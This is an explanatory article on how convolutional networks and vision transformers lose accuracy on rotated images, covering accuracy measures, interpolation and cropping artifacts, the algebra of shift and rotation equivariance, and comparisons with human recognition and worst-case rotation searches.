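# Image rotation and object recognition in convolutional networks and people

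## What it means to test recognition on rotated images

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph. Classifiers mostly learn from photographs of upright objects, and many make far more errors when the picture is tilted. Jérémie, Daucé and Perrinet (2024), in *Foveated Retinotopy Improves Classification and Localization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect on ResNet-101, a widely used classifier. It labelled 81.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly, but accuracy fell to 46.1% when they rotated each photograph to the angle at which the classifier did worst on it. People often recognise tilted or upside-down objects with little loss of accuracy, so the result looks like a basic difference between machine and human vision, though the size of that difference depends a good deal on the details of the test.

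ResNet-101 is a convolutional network (CNN), a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image. At each position, the network multiplies the filter's grid of numbers by the pixels beneath it and adds up the products, so a filter that matches a vertical edge gives a large value wherever the image has one. Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs, and the next layer slides its own filters over these maps. The last layer gives a probability for every possible label, and the most probable label counts as the network's answer.

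Training sets the numbers in the filters. For each training photograph, the computer calculates a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and then adjusts the filters to reduce the loss. Most of the networks in rotation research were trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers can test a network that has already been trained, called a pretrained network, as it is or adapt it to another task. In *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models*, Jérémie and Perrinet (2022) took VGG-16, an older CNN, froze its filters and retrained only its last layer to detect whether a picture contains an animal. With 2,000 training pictures, it reached 97% accuracy. The same design trained from scratch, with the limited computing they allowed it, reached 64%. Adapting a pretrained network takes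 little computing and works well, but the adapted network also keeps whatever it learned from ImageNet about which way up things go.

### Turning the picture and turning the object

An object in an image can be rotated in the image plane or in depth. Image-plane rotation turns the flat picture about a point, as when a photograph hangs crooked or upside down. Rotation in depth turns the object in space, so that different surfaces come into view. An upside-down photograph of a chair still contains everything the upright one did, whereas a view of the chair from below shows the underside of the seat and may hide the back.

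The difference between rotation in depth and rotation in the plane matters for people too. Center, Gephart and colleagues (2022), in *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones*, flashed pictures for about a tenth of a second and asked whether each showed an intact object or a scrambled one. Accuracy was 86% for typical views and 79% for views made atypical by rotating the object in depth. When they rotated the pictures in the plane instead, mostly by 180 degrees, the effect was not statistically significant. There may still be a small effect, but a result about one kind of rotation should not be assumed to hold for the other.

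### Naming, reporting and drawing boxes

Researchers use "recognition" and "detection" just as loosely, for three different tasks. One is naming the object, which on ImageNet means choosing among 1,000 labels. Another is reporting whether a kind of object is present, as in "is there an animal in this picture?" Psychologists like this question because people can answer it very quickly without memorising a long list of labels. The third is drawing a box around the object. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), an account of the competition built on ImageNet, reserves the term "object detection" for listing the categories in an image and putting a box around every instance. *OverFeat* (2013), which describes a network for all these tasks, ranks detection as harder than classification, and detection scoring also penalises boxes around things that are not there.

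In psychology journals, "animal detection" means reporting whether an image contains an animal, while "object detection" in computer vision includes locating each object with a bounding box. Most of the evidence on rotation concerns naming objects or reporting whether they are present. An error in naming may not be an error in reporting presence. For example, a network that mistakes a tilted spaniel for a setter has still correctly reported an animal.

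Two terms from mathematics help to say what each task demands. Write *f* for the network, *x* for the image and *T* for a transformation such as a quarter turn. The network is invariant to *T* if the output stays the same:

f(T(x)) = f(x)

It is equivariant to *T* if the output changes in a matching, predictable way, which means that some transformation *T′* of the output satisfies

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x))

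*Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) treats invariance as the special case of equivariance in which *T′* leaves the output unchanged. Naming an object or reporting its presence requires invariance, since a dog is still a dog when the image is rotated. Drawing a box around an object requires something closer to equivariance, because the box has to follow the object. The correct box also has to be recalculated after rotation. A pencil 100 pixels long and 10 wide fits a 100 by 10 box when it lies flat, but at 45 degrees the smallest upright box around it measures about 78 by 78.

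Invariance and accuracy are separate properties. A network that gave each image the same wrong label at every angle would be perfectly invariant to rotation but have zero accuracy.

### Three ways to count errors

Three common measures each summarise the results in a single number. Fixed-angle accuracy is the share of images that a network recognises when all are rotated by the same angle. Random-rotation accuracy is the share it recognises when each image is rotated by a random angle. Worst-case accuracy is the share it recognises when each image is rotated by the angle that makes it hardest for the network to recognise.

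They can diverge widely, as when a network recognises three photographs upright but fails on each at a different one of the other three quarter turns.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average over angles | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | right | wrong | right | right | 75% | wrong |
| Photograph B | right | right | wrong | right | 75% | wrong |
| Photograph C | right | right | right | wrong | 75% | wrong |
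| Accuracy | 100% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 75% | 0% |

The network is right in nine of the twelve cases, and it gets at most one in three photographs wrong at any single angle. Its worst-case accuracy is still zero, because each photograph has at least one angle at which the network fails.

In symbols, let *c(i, θ)* be 1 if the network recognises image *i* at angle *θ* and 0 if it does not. With *N* images:

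- fixed-angle accuracy: A(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ c(i, θ)
- random-rotation accuracy, on average: the mean of A(θ) over the permitted angles
- worst-case accuracy: (1/N) Σᵢ min_θ c(i, θ)

Worst-case accuracy can never exceed the lowest accuracy at any fixed angle, and it is usually well below it because different images fail at different angles. For ResNet-101, the lowest accuracy that Jérémie and colleagues found at any one angle was 66.8%, about 20 points above the worst-case figure. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports results for ResNet-50, a smaller network, with rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.0% on upright images, 67.9% at random angles and 45.0% in the worst case.

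Worst-case accuracy also depends on which angles are searched and how the worst one is chosen. A wider range of angles or a finer grid gives each image more chances to fail, so accuracy can fall but not rise. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles and counted an image as misclassified if any of them produced a wrong label. Jérémie and colleagues instead checked the label only at the angle with the highest loss, which is slightly more lenient. Suppose that at one angle the network gives a probability of 0.40 to the right label and 0.45 to a wrong one, while at another it gives 0.35 to the right label and no more than 0.20 to any other. The loss is higher at the second angle, where the network's answer is correct, so the image passes Jérémie and colleagues' test but fails Engstrom and colleagues' test.

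Results on randomly rotated images estimate the everyday error rate for a camera that may end up at any angle. If an adversary can choose the angle, the worst-case result is the appropriate measure.

### What else changes when software rotates an image

A printed photograph stays the same when someone turns it on a table. A digital one does not, because its pixels sit on a square grid. Rotation by an angle *θ* about the centre sends the pixel at (u, v) to

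(u cos θ − v sin θ, u sin θ + v cos θ)

Rotating an image by 30 degrees moves a pixel ten steps to the right of the centre to (8.66, 5), where the grid has no pixel. The software therefore fills in values by interpolation. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest original pixel, which makes edges jagged, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, which blurs edges slightly. The pixels of a square image fall exactly on the grid only when the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees.

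The choice of interpolation method can change the results considerably. *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022) reports worst-case accuracies that differ by more than 15% between interpolation methods, for a ResNet-50 adapted to photographs of birds. Two laboratories can easily use different methods without noticing. According to *Training or Architecture?* (2021), nearest-neighbour is the default in the popular software library PyTorch, while Engstrom and colleagues used bilinear interpolation. Interpolation can also create a mismatch between training and testing. *Harmformer* (2024) points out that some standard benchmarks train networks on sharp, upright images and test them on rotated ones, so the test introduces interpolation errors along with rotation. *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions* (2025) describes networks that in theory should do equally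 well with or without rotated training images. In practice a gap remained, which the paper attributes partly to interpolation.

Rotation can also cut off a picture's corners. When a square picture turns by 45 degrees inside a square frame, about 17% of the picture leaves the frame and an equal area of the frame is left empty. Software commonly fills the gaps with black, so the network receives a picture with missing content and four black triangles that ordinary photographs don't contain. Edixhoven and colleagues blacked out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both training and test images. This keeps the outline the same at every angle but removes about a fifth of the picture.

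As a different control, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around each image before rotating it, so that nothing could fall outside the frame, and trained a ResNet-50 on the bordered images. Its accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 23.8% in the worst case, which rules out lost corners as the main explanation. The fill does have some effect, though. Networks trained with black fill did markedly worse on images whose gaps held a mirror image of the picture, and networks trained with mirrored fill did markedly worse on images with black fill. The ResNet-101 result at the start of this section comes from images without a circular mask, but the corners are unlikely to account for that drop either, because a version that Jérémie and colleagues retrained on masked images fell even further, to 39.3%.

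Side effects of this sort can also be mistaken for findings about vision. Jérémie and Perrinet retrained networks on altered images, including rotated ones, and found that the networks did best at multiples of 90 degrees. They suggested that pretraining was responsible. It may be, but a square picture also keeps its corners and needs no interpolation at those angles.

### What a fair comparison with people requires

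Comparing networks with people adds further difficulties, the first being that scores depend on the number of possible answers. A blind guess is right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question, 6.25% with 16 choices and 0.1% with 1,000. Correct guesses also make any drop in recognition look smaller. If an observer recognises 90% of upright pictures and 50% of rotated ones, and guesses at the rest, the scores will be about 90% and 50% with 1,000 choices. With only two choices they will be 95% and 75%, which reduces the measured drop from 40 points to 20.

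ImageNet's labels are too specific for testing people, since over a hundred of them are dog breeds. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) grouped a subset of them into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. People clicked on one of the 16 categories. A network's answer was the category whose labels had the highest total probability. The study rotated images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, which avoids most of the problems with corners and interpolation.

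Viewing time is harder to match. A standard CNN processes an image in a single pass, while a person with time to spare can look again and think about it. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a backward mask, a pattern meant to cut short further visual processing. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found that viewing time can determine the outcome of a comparison. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, they tested objects rotated in depth, with two possible answers. People scored 69.8% on the rotated objects after 40 milliseconds, 88.4% after 150 and 98.9% with unlimited time. The best of the five networks that worked from images alone scored 70.1%, about the same as people at 40 milliseconds but 29 points below them with unlimited time. No single exposure time is correct, so a human score is hard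 to interpret without its viewing time.

The images and the way they are chosen must also match. Ollikka and colleagues selected their rotated views using another network, EfficientNet, taking 51 that it labelled correctly and 45 that it got wrong. Selecting images this way may put networks in general at a disadvantage. On the 51 views that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the best network's score rose to 82%. People still did better, with a nearly perfect score, but the gap was much narrower.

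*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which the difference between people and machines came entirely from the choice of images. Earlier researchers had cropped photographs to the smallest piece that people could still recognise. Trimming that piece slightly further cut the share of people who recognised it by 71 percentage points, but cut machine performance by only 14. When Funke and colleagues instead started from the smallest pieces that a network could recognise, trimming them cut the network's performance by 99 points.

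Worst-case accuracy is also hard to measure in people. To find the most harmful angle for a given person and picture, an experimenter would have to show that person the same picture many times, and after the first few showings the person would be relying largely on memory. Geirhos and colleagues never showed anyone the same image twice in an experiment. Human scores of this kind are averages over pictures at set angles, so they should be compared with the network's fixed-angle or random-rotation accuracy.

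Accuracy on rotated images and the drop from upright accuracy measure different things. When Jérémie and Perrinet used the original VGG-16 to report whether a picture contained an animal, random rotation reduced its accuracy from 99% to 85%. They called the lower figure on par with people, who score about 80% on such tasks, but the network had still lost 14 points. The human figure also came from a different set of pictures, on which VGG-16 scored 95% without rotation. Comparing how well people and networks tolerate rotation requires upright and rotated scores for both on the same pictures. It also helps to state the drop both in points and as a share of the upright score. ResNet-101's fall from 81.7% to 46.1% is a drop of 36 points, or 44% of its upright score. Two observers with the same accuracy and the same drop may still fail on quite different pictures, so a separate measure, error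 consistency, is needed to show whether they make the same mistakes.

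## Why convolution copes with shifts but not with rotation

By definition, convolution applies each filter at every position in an image without rotating it. If a dog moves to the left of the picture, the same filters match its outlines in the new place. If the picture is turned on its side, the dog's vertical outlines become horizontal, and the filters that matched them no longer do.

### The algebra of shifts and rotations

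Let *f* now stand for the image instead of the network, with *f(y)* the brightness at pixel *y*, and let *k* be a filter. The filter's response at position *x* is

(f ∗ k)(x) = Σ_y f(y) k(y − x)

Shifting the image by *t* produces a new image *Sf*, where (Sf)(y) = f(y − t). Its response map is

(Sf ∗ k)(x) = Σ_y f(y − t) k(y − x)
= Σ_y f(y) k(y − (x − t))
= (f ∗ k)(x − t)

The second line renames *y − t* as *y*, which doesn't change the sum because it runs over all pixels. The last line is the original response map, shifted by *t*. Shifting and then filtering therefore gives the same result as filtering and then shifting, so convolution is equivariant to shifts.

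Convolution is equivariant to shifts, so when an image shifts, its feature maps shift too. Many CNNs finish with global average pooling, which makes the output invariant by replacing each map with its average. A shifted map contains the same values in different places, so its average and everything the network calculates from it stay the same.

Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, carry out the same calculation for rotation. Let *R* be a quarter turn, so that (Rf)(y) = f(R⁻¹y). Then

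(Rf ∗ k)(x) = Σ_y f(R⁻¹y) k(y − x)
= Σ_y f(y) k(Ry − x)
= Σ_y f(y) k(R(y − R⁻¹x))

The filter now appears with an *R* inside it, which makes it a rotated filter, R⁻¹k. In short:

(Rf) ∗ k = R(f ∗ (R⁻¹k))

Convolving the rotated image with *k* therefore gives the same map as convolving the upright image with the rotated filter R⁻¹*k* and then rotating the result. Unless R⁻¹*k* equals *k*, the new map is not a rotated copy of the old one. The second line follows from the first because a quarter turn maps the pixel grid exactly onto itself. At other angles, interpolation makes the identity approximate, but the filter still has the wrong orientation.

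### A worked example

A 3×3 filter in which every row is (−1, 0, 1) responds to edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right. On a patch in which every row is (0, 0, 1), each row contributes 1, so the response is 3.

A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the bright column to the top, so the patch has one row of (1, 1, 1) and two rows of zeros. The bright row contributes −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so the response is 0. A half turn instead moves the bright column to the left, and the response is −3. Most CNNs then apply a rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to 0, so the output after the half turn is also 0.

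The edge itself has not become any fainter, and a filter with the right orientation would still find it. Suppose the network has four filters, each a quarter turn from the next. After the rectifier, their responses are:

| Bright side of the patch | Filter for right | Filter for top | Filter for left | Filter for bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (upright image) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top (quarter turn) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
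| Left (half turn) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom (three-quarter turn) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The response of 3 moves from one filter's map, or channel, to another. The channels together still contain the same responses, but the next layer has a separate weight for each channel, and those weights don't move with the response.

### What happens in later layers

A second-layer filter could detect a shape with a bright-top edge above a bright-right edge. The filter adds the "top" channel's value one step above its position to the "right" channel's value one step below, subtracts 4, and passes the result through the rectifier. If each edge produces a single response of 3, the upright shape gives 3 + 3 − 4 = 2.

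After a quarter turn anticlockwise, the upper edge moves to the left and becomes a bright-left edge, while the lower edge moves to the right and becomes a bright-top edge. The second-layer filter can still receive the "top" response at some position, but there is no response in the "right" channel below it. The filter's highest total anywhere in the image is 3, and 3 − 4 is negative, so the rectifier gives 0 everywhere.

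Pooling over position cannot correct this, because the map's largest value has fallen from 2 to 0 and its average has also fallen to 0. Pooling discards where a filter responded, which is all that a shift changes. A rotation also changes which filters respond and the relative positions of their responses. The error can grow in later layers, since a third-layer filter that depends on this shape no longer detects it. Other second-layer filters may respond to the rotated arrangement, and the last layer will count their responses towards whatever labels they supported in upright photographs.

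### When a network would be equivariant

One way to avoid the problem is to make every filter symmetric, so that R⁻¹k = k. The identity then reduces to (Rf) ∗ k = R(f ∗ k), the same rule that holds for shifts, and pooling over position gives the same result at every quarter turn. But a 3×3 filter with this symmetry has only three free numbers instead of nine: one for the centre, one shared by the corners and one shared by the middles of the sides. Its response to a bright column is twice the corner value plus the side value, and its response to a bright row is the same, so it cannot distinguish a vertical edge from a horizontal one. Cohen and Welling object more generally that a network whose features are already invariant cannot determine whether the parts of an object are in the right arrangement.

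The other way is to use a set of filters that is closed under rotation, like the four in the table. As Cohen and Welling note, the stack of maps is then equivariant even though no single map is. Later layers must follow the same pattern, so the two-part shape above would need three more second-layer filters, each with its layout rotated and its input channels exchanged to match ("right" for "top", "top" for "left", and so on). To make the answer invariant, the last layer must also treat the four versions alike, for instance by adding them. Group-equivariant networks have these rules built in.

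In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) built two three-layer toy networks, one with round, symmetric filters and one with filters that were rotated copies of one another. They measured both and confirmed that the first was perfectly invariant to quarter turns and the second perfectly equivariant.

An ordinary CNN can learn such a set of filters, and its early layers partly do. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and found ten rotated copies of a filter that detects curves. Each curve detector in a later layer drew on earlier ones with the same orientation, and the layout of its weights rotated to match. But some families of filters were incomplete, and in the middle layers rotated copies became less prominent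 while left-right mirror pairs, such as pairs of dog-snout detectors, became common.

Training plausibly explains this. The loss depends only on the labels the network gives to its training photographs, so a rotated copy of a filter is useful only if those photographs contain the rotated pattern. Upright photographs contain curves at every angle and dogs facing left or right, but few upside-down dogs.

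Earlier work on AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, fits this account. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) describes learning a mapping from an image's features to those of the same image rotated by 90 degrees. The mapping worked well in the first few layers. With upside-down mirror images, which were also absent from the training data, the remaining classification error rose somewhat with depth. Good early filters are therefore weak evidence that a whole network will tolerate rotation.

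### Shift invariance has limits too

The shift argument assumes that the network computes a response at every position, that the image has no borders, and that the last layers ignore position. Most CNNs break at least one of these conditions.

Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, trained networks on small objects at the left of a black canvas, then tested them on the same objects across the whole canvas. Of seven CNNs that started from random weights, only DenseNet-121 was consistently accurate at new positions. AlexNet and VGG-16 performed at chance. When Biscione and Bowers added global average pooling to VGG-16, its score rose to 98%, as the theory predicts. ResNet-50 already has this pooling but still did badly, possibly because of subsampling.

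Subsampling means computing or keeping responses only at regular intervals, such as every second position, to save computation. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of a filter that responds only when a part of an object is exactly at its centre. If the network keeps only the even-numbered positions, moving the part one pixel, from an even position to an odd one, removes the response. The intervals multiply across successive layers. In the CNN InceptionResNetV2 the combined interval is 60 pixels, so exact invariance holds only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both across and down, which is one shift in 3,600.

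They measured the consequences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. With ordinary crops, a one-pixel diagonal shift changed ResNet-50's answer for 6% or 14% of images, depending on which software library's version of the network they used. When they first shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, those figures rose to 20% and 29%. The second test is harsher because the networks had rarely seen objects at that size, but the experimenters applied one fixed shift that a person would not notice, rather than searching for harmful ones.

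Blurring the responses before subsampling helps because it spreads each response over neighbouring positions, so part of it remains when some of those positions are removed. It doesn't guarantee the same result after a shift, because the rectifier can still treat shifted copies of a signal differently. In one example, two copies of a signal, one pixel apart, become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0) after blurring and subsampling. Both add up to 8, but if the next step suppresses everything below 5, the first signal disappears and part of the second remains. In tests with small photographs on black backgrounds, networks with this kind of blurring still changed their answers about 15% of the time.

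Borders cause a separate problem because a filter near the edge of an image reaches beyond it, where software usually supplies zeros. A network can use these zeros to determine where things are. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) reports that a network with a single convolutional layer, followed by pooling over all positions, learned to classify the location of a patch in an image perfectly. This would be impossible with ideal convolution and pooling. The network can do it by learning filters whose response to the patch falls inside the output map for some locations and outside it for others.

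Newer and larger models are still sensitive to small shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated a slight turn of the camera, in which one column of pixels leaves the picture and a new one enters on the other side. They used features from DINOv2, a model trained on a very large image collection, to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For about 38% of images, some one-pixel shift changed the closest match. The class label changed for only about 7%. A CNN built for exact invariance to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other, still gave a different match for about one image in ten when the shift was realistic.

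These failures have a different cause from the failure under rotation. Azulay and Weiss trained a small CNN without subsampling and found that it was invariant to shifts, with accuracy of about 80%, similar to that of a version with subsampling. Removing subsampling does not reorient a CNN's filters, so the same network would still not be guaranteed to be invariant to rotation. Rotation can also cause subsampling errors before the change of orientation matters much, because rotating an image by just one degree moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 1.7 pixels.

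### Vision transformers

Many recent vision systems use vision transformers instead of CNNs. The original design, introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), cuts the image into square patches. With patches 16 pixels wide, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a patch embedding, by multiplying its pixels by learned weights and adding up the products. It then adds a position encoding, a second list of numbers that marks the patch's place in the grid.

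Self-attention next combines information across the patches. For each patch, the model calculates how well its numbers match those of every other patch, and uses the results as weights in an average over all the patches. Self-attention alone doesn't take the patches' positions into account, so rotating or scrambling the grid of patches reorders the outputs in the same way but doesn't otherwise change them.

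The other two steps break the symmetry. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the patch embedding as a convolution whose filter moves a whole patch at a time. As in the 3×3 example, a quarter turn of the image therefore rotates the contents of each patch but not the filter's weights.

The position encoding adds a second mismatch. If the top-left patch shows a dog's ear, a quarter turn anticlockwise moves the ear to the bottom left, where the model adds the encoding for that position. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, state that adding position encodings is equivariant only if rotation leaves the whole set of encodings unchanged. Fu and colleagues meet this condition by giving the same encoding to any four positions that quarter turns carry into one another, such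 as the four corners. On a 14 by 14 grid, that leaves 49 different encodings instead of 196. A standard transformer learns a separate encoding for every position, and nothing forces them to match in this way. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) also identifies position encoding as the reason exact rotation equivariance is hard to enforce in transformers.

Standard vision transformers lack even the CNN's partial guarantee for shifts. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the fixed grid that divides the image into patches. When an image moves by five pixels, the grid stays in place and cuts every object differently. A shift by exactly one patch avoids this, but each patch then receives its neighbour's position encoding. According to *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023), self-attention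 over the whole image preserves shifts, while patch embedding and position encoding do not. The original vision transformer had to learn all spatial relations between patches from its training images.

### What the theory leaves open

An ordinary CNN or transformer has no algebraic guarantee of invariance to rotation, but we can't predict from the algebra how many photographs a particular network will get wrong. Features can change a good deal without changing the label, as they did in Shifman and Weiss's test of DINOv2. Some objects, such as an orange seen from above, look much the same at any angle. A network can also learn invariance without any symmetry in its filters, by connecting both the features of upright dogs and the features of dogs on their sides to the label "dog". Biscione and Bowers observed something similar with shifts, as every network they tested was more accurate at new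 positions when it had first been trained on ImageNet.

Rotation equivariance in a network's earlier layers is a poor guide to how stable its output will be when an image is rotated. Bruintjes and colleagues measured the effect of quarter turns on four CNNs, a vision transformer and a related model, all trained on ImageNet. The transformer had less rotation equivariance than the CNNs in its intermediate layers, but the most of any model after the final pooling step. ResNeXt-101 and Inception-v3, the two CNNs with the most equivariance in their earlier layers, had the least after that step. Finding out how much accuracy a particular model loses therefore requires testing it on rotated photographs.

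## How far pretrained classifiers fall when images are rotated

In three studies of ordinary networks trained in the usual way on ImageNet, rotating the test photographs reduced accuracy by 8 to 36 percentage points. Jérémie and Perrinet tested VGG-16, Jérémie and colleagues tested ResNet-101, and Engstrom and colleagues tested ResNet-50. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tasks and in how the angles were chosen.

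| Network and task | Rotation | Upright | Random angles | Hardest single angle | Worst angle for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, animal or no animal | any angle | 99% | 85% | – | – |
| VGG-16, artifact or no artifact | any angle | 98% | 83% | – | – |
| ResNet-101, 1,000 labels | any angle, in 15° steps | 81.7% | – | 66.8% | 46.1% |
| ResNet-50, 1,000 labels | up to 30° either way | 76.0% | 67.9% | – | 45.0% |

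### Average losses

VGG-16 has no output for "animal", so Jérémie and Perrinet added up the probabilities it gave to all of ImageNet's animal labels, such as "German shepherd", and counted a total above 0.5 as detecting an animal. They did the same for artifacts (human-made objects such as umbrellas). Each test used 1,200 photographs, half with the target and half without. Random rotation raised the error rate from 1% to 15% for animals and from 2% to 17% for artifacts.

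On a yes-or-no question like this, correct guesses make the drop in score look smaller. After a correction for guessing, the share of animal pictures that VGG-16 recognised fell from 98% to 70%, twice the drop in its uncorrected score.

The upright score may also be too high, because the photographs came from ImageNet and some may have been in VGG-16's training set. That may be why the network scored only 95% on the separate set of pictures used to test people. Part of the 14-point drop may therefore have occurred because rotation removed the network's advantage on familiar pictures.

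VGG-16 seems to have been more accurate on upside-down pictures than on tilted ones. Its accuracy stayed at 99% when Jérémie and Perrinet mirrored the pictures left to right, and was 96% when they flipped them top to bottom. A top-to-bottom flip is a half turn combined with a left-right mirroring, so the half turn probably lowers accuracy by only about three points. Accuracy also peaked at multiples of 90 degrees, so the angles in between caused most of the average drop. Corners and interpolation may again explain part of this pattern. Ordinary photographs are also full of horizontal and vertical lines, and these may help because they stay horizontal or vertical after a quarter turn.

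Jérémie and colleagues tested ResNet-101 on the harder task of choosing among 1,000 labels. They rotated each of 50,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set to 24 angles, 15 degrees apart. The error rate rose in much the same way for clockwise and anticlockwise rotations, from 18% for upright photographs to a peak of 33% at around 160 degrees.

The network classified 66.8% of photographs correctly at the hardest single angle and 46.1% in the worst case. At least 20.7% of all photographs were therefore classified correctly at that angle but misclassified at some other one, so the network's errors on them were not caused by turning them nearly upside down.

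ResNet-50's worst-case accuracy was almost the same as ResNet-101's, even though Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by no more than 30 degrees. Larger rotations could still do more harm, since other differences between the tests may explain the similar results. The networks were different, and Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles within a range where steps of 15 degrees would give only five. They also used the stricter rule for counting failures.

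### How much of the drop comes from repeated attempts

Worst-case accuracy can fall a long way even when no single transformation is especially hard for the network. Jérémie and colleagues showed this by shifting each photograph to 121 positions on an 11 by 11 grid, with pixels that left one side re-entering on the other. ResNet-101's average accuracy was similar at every position, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 55.9% when they picked the worst position for each photograph.

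When 121 shifts of each photograph are tried, small and irregular changes in the network's output can be enough to cause an error on at least one of them. The wrapping also contributes, because it can split an object between opposite edges of the frame. Some of the worst-case drop under rotation must also come from repeated attempts. But rotation caused the larger drop with only 24 rotations per photograph, and it reduced average accuracy by up to 15 points, which shifting did not.

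The same kind of search also lowers the accuracy of vision transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports that, under the worst shift of up to six pixels, the smaller of two ordinary vision transformers lost 25% of its original accuracy and the larger lost 14%.

Changes of size reduced accuracy more than rotations or shifts did. When Jérémie and colleagues shrank each photograph by the most harmful factor, down to a tenth of its width, ResNet-101 performed at chance. Enlarging photographs tenfold also brought accuracy close to chance. These tests are hard to compare with rotation because they remove so much of the picture, while a rotated photograph keeps nearly all its detail. At a tenth of its width, a photograph fills only about 22 by 22 pixels of the network's 224 by 224 input, and a tenfold enlargement leaves only a small, blurred part of it.

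### Searching for the most harmful rotation

Engstrom and colleagues treated the search for a harmful rotation as a problem of maximising the network's loss. Let *x* be the image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss. Let *T* rotate the image by *θ* about its centre and then shift it by *δu* pixels across and *δv* pixels down. The aim is to find

max L(T(x; θ, δu, δv), y)

over all permitted values of *θ*, *δu* and *δv*. On ImageNet they allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels, roughly 10% of the image size, in each direction. They compared three ways of searching:

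- Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 versions of each image.
- Worst-of-10 tries ten combinations drawn at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and calculates how the loss would change if each of the three numbers changed slightly. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats this 200 times.

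The results for the standard ResNet-50 were:

| Rotation and shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.96% |
| One random combination | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 63.12% |
| Worst-of-10 | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 31.42% |

Two hundred steps of gradient search did hardly more damage than a single random choice, and ten random choices did far more than either.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. With rotations alone, accuracy was 67.90% at random angles and 44.98% on the worst-case grid. With shifts alone, it was 73.24% and 60.42%. The classifier labeled 13.6% of the images correctly at every rotation in the grid but mislabeled them under at least one combination of rotation and shift.

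A short calculation shows why ten random attempts go so far. If a fraction *q* of all permitted combinations causes an error on a given image, the chance that ten attempts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

If a classifier fails on 20% of the combinations of rotation and translation for an image, ten random attempts have an 89% chance of finding at least one failure, but the chance is only 18% if it fails on 2%. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had few harmful combinations, but a sizeable share failed at 20% or more. Ten attempts will therefore expose nearly all of these fragile images, while finding the rare errors on the others requires testing something closer to a full grid.

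### Why gradient search fails

Gradient search only moves uphill from its starting angle, so it can miss a rotation that causes an error. Suppose that the loss for a photograph is 0.2 at 0 degrees, 0.5 at 4 degrees, 0.2 at 10 degrees and 2.3 at 20 degrees. A search that begins at 2 degrees climbs to 4 and stops there, because the loss falls on both sides. At 4 degrees the network still gives the correct label a probability of 61%, so the search ends without finding an error. It never reaches 20 degrees, where the probability is only 10% and the network's answer is probably wrong.

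Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual images and found many low peaks of this kind. The angles that caused errors were scattered, with harmless angles between them.

The result surprised researchers because gradient search works well for the better-known type of adversarial attack, which changes every pixel value by a tiny amount. A pixel attack can adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers at once, and in earlier experiments the loss peaks it reached were similar in height, so it mattered little which one the search found. A rotation with a shift has only three numbers to adjust, and its loss peaks differ greatly in height.

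Gradient search failed even more badly on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes. A standard network's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.7% under gradient search but to 2.8% under grid search. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the loss had fewer low peaks but was flat over large regions, where the gradient gave the search no direction to follow. Accuracy was 79.8% under gradient search and 26.0% under grid search. Testing with gradient search alone would have made all of these networks seem much more robust than they were.

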